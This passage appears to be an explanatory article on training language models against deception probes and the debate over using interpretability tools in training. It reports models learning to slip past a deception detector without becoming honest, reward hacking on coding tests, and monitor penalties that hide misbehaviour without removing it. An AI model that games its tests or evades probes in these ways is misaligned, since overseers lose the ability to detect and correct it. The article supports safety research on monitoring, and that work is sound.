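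where the distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities for its text have changed.

Training produced an honest model when both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were high enough. If either is too low, models may learn to get past the detector without becoming honest. A high $\alpha$ penalizes detected deception heavily. A high $\beta$ keeps the model close to the original, which was mostly honest, so it probably wouldn't help if the original model already deceived.

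For all four models in the study, honest versions passed as many tests as versions trained with no incentive to cheat, as long as both penalties were high enough. Retraining the probe during the run made little difference to how often training produced an honest model. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 post by a researcher at Aether, a group that studies how to monitor models, discusses the experiments in detail.

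The conditions are hard to apply elsewhere, because designers find out what counts as "high enough" by checking the results. In the coding task, they can check whether a program contains the test answers. For a lie that nobody can check independently, they would have to set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without knowing whether they had succeeded.

When people can check for cheating directly, it is less clear that they need a probe. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small experiment on cheating that is visible in the output. The cheating was mostly low-effort and obvious, and the hidden cheating that a probe would be most useful for almost never arose. But the Aether post cites a programming experiment in which a penalty from a probe that was only about 80% accurate stopped the cheating in every run. The probe did better than a direct check that the researchers had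 deliberately made 10% inaccurate, possibly because it detected early signs of cheating.

### The dispute over training on inspection tools

The main objection predates these experiments. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model reached that output or on the techniques people use to analyse it, because people need those techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving.

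The Aether post replies that all alignment training relies on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that no measure should be ruled out in advance. On this view, developers should keep some measures out of training, choose ones that are uncorrelated with those they trained on, and use them to check the result. Probes suit this better than written reasoning does, because developers can hold out probes from other layers or train new ones afterwards, while two monitors that read the same text are likely to miss the same things.

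McGrath proposes a similar division, in which tools that need little compute would guide training and slower, more thorough ones would test the finished model once before release. He concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so they might fail together. How well the proposal works depends on how independent the two sets of tools are, and according to the Aether post, researchers are still working out how to measure that.

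Critics also doubt that moving a probe from the loss to the reward makes much difference. They argue that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so it may reach the same result more slowly, and that the experiments so far have used too little of it to tell. The Aether post accepts part of this argument. Penalties from a monitor that reads written reasoning can remove the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour, even though no gradient passes through that monitor either. The proof about policy gradients rules out one kind of pressure on a probe, but it doesn't show how long the probe will stay reliable under other kinds.

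Some participants think the answer depends on how deeply the signal captures the model's computation. A linear probe may read a by-product that the model could lose without doing any worse at its task. If the signal instead tracks a structure the model needs to think well, losing that structure would hurt performance more than dropping the bad behaviour, so training should remove the behaviour. High probe accuracy can't show that the model needs the structure, so this argument requires evidence from patching or a similar method for the behaviour in question.

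*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about language models, but suggests that safe systems of another kind might need rewards based on their internal states. Its example is compassion. People feel good when they believe that a friend they can't see is happy, so some reward in the brain must respond to that belief. Yet people don't generally lose their compassion by learning to hide such beliefs from themselves.

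Byrnes's explanation is that the brain keeps beliefs and desires separate and updates them differently. Beliefs change to fit what happens, while the reward trains desires. The reward can therefore depend on beliefs without directly changing them. In a language model it would change them directly, because the same weights serve both beliefs and desires. Byrnes admits that indirect routes to failure remain, and that human compassion is less reliable than it seems in theory. One reader suggested confining the reward's updates to the parameters responsible for a model's desires, but added that such parameters may not exist. Computing the reward from a frozen copy of the model also stops it from changing the beliefs it depends on. But Byrnes wants the reward to depend on the beliefs of the model in training, and with a frozen copy it no longer does.

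The last disagreement is about whether anyone should work on these methods at all. Opponents fear that leading AI companies will adopt whatever works and lose their means of auditing models. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 post by a researcher who has worked on such methods, argues that nobody yet knows how much damage they do, and that researchers should find out before anyone deploys them. Some goals, such as getting a model to act for the right reasons and not only because it knows someone is watching, may also be much easier to specify using its internals than its output. The post adds that interpretability hasn't yet proved itself as a way to audit models, so it may be less useful for that purpose than critics assume.

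Its writer worries most about training that keeps refitting the probe as the model changes. A fixed probe might fail while a new one still works, but repeated refitting pushes the model toward representations from which no probe can read the concept. Taufeeque and colleagues' result doesn't remove that worry, because they measured how refitting affected honesty in one kind of task, while the worry is about what people will be able to read from a model after much longer training.

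The post also predicts that leading developers won't use these methods soon, because their training systems are complicated and changes are risky. Critics reply that running a probe on finished text and adding its score to the reward would take a competent engineer a few days. Goodfire's customers may not have to build this themselves, because in July 2026 the company announced a private trial of its Silico platform and showed it reproducing *Features as Rewards*. In August, its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* podcast that developers will have to control what models learn during training, though he thinks some training techniques are risky enough to avoid.
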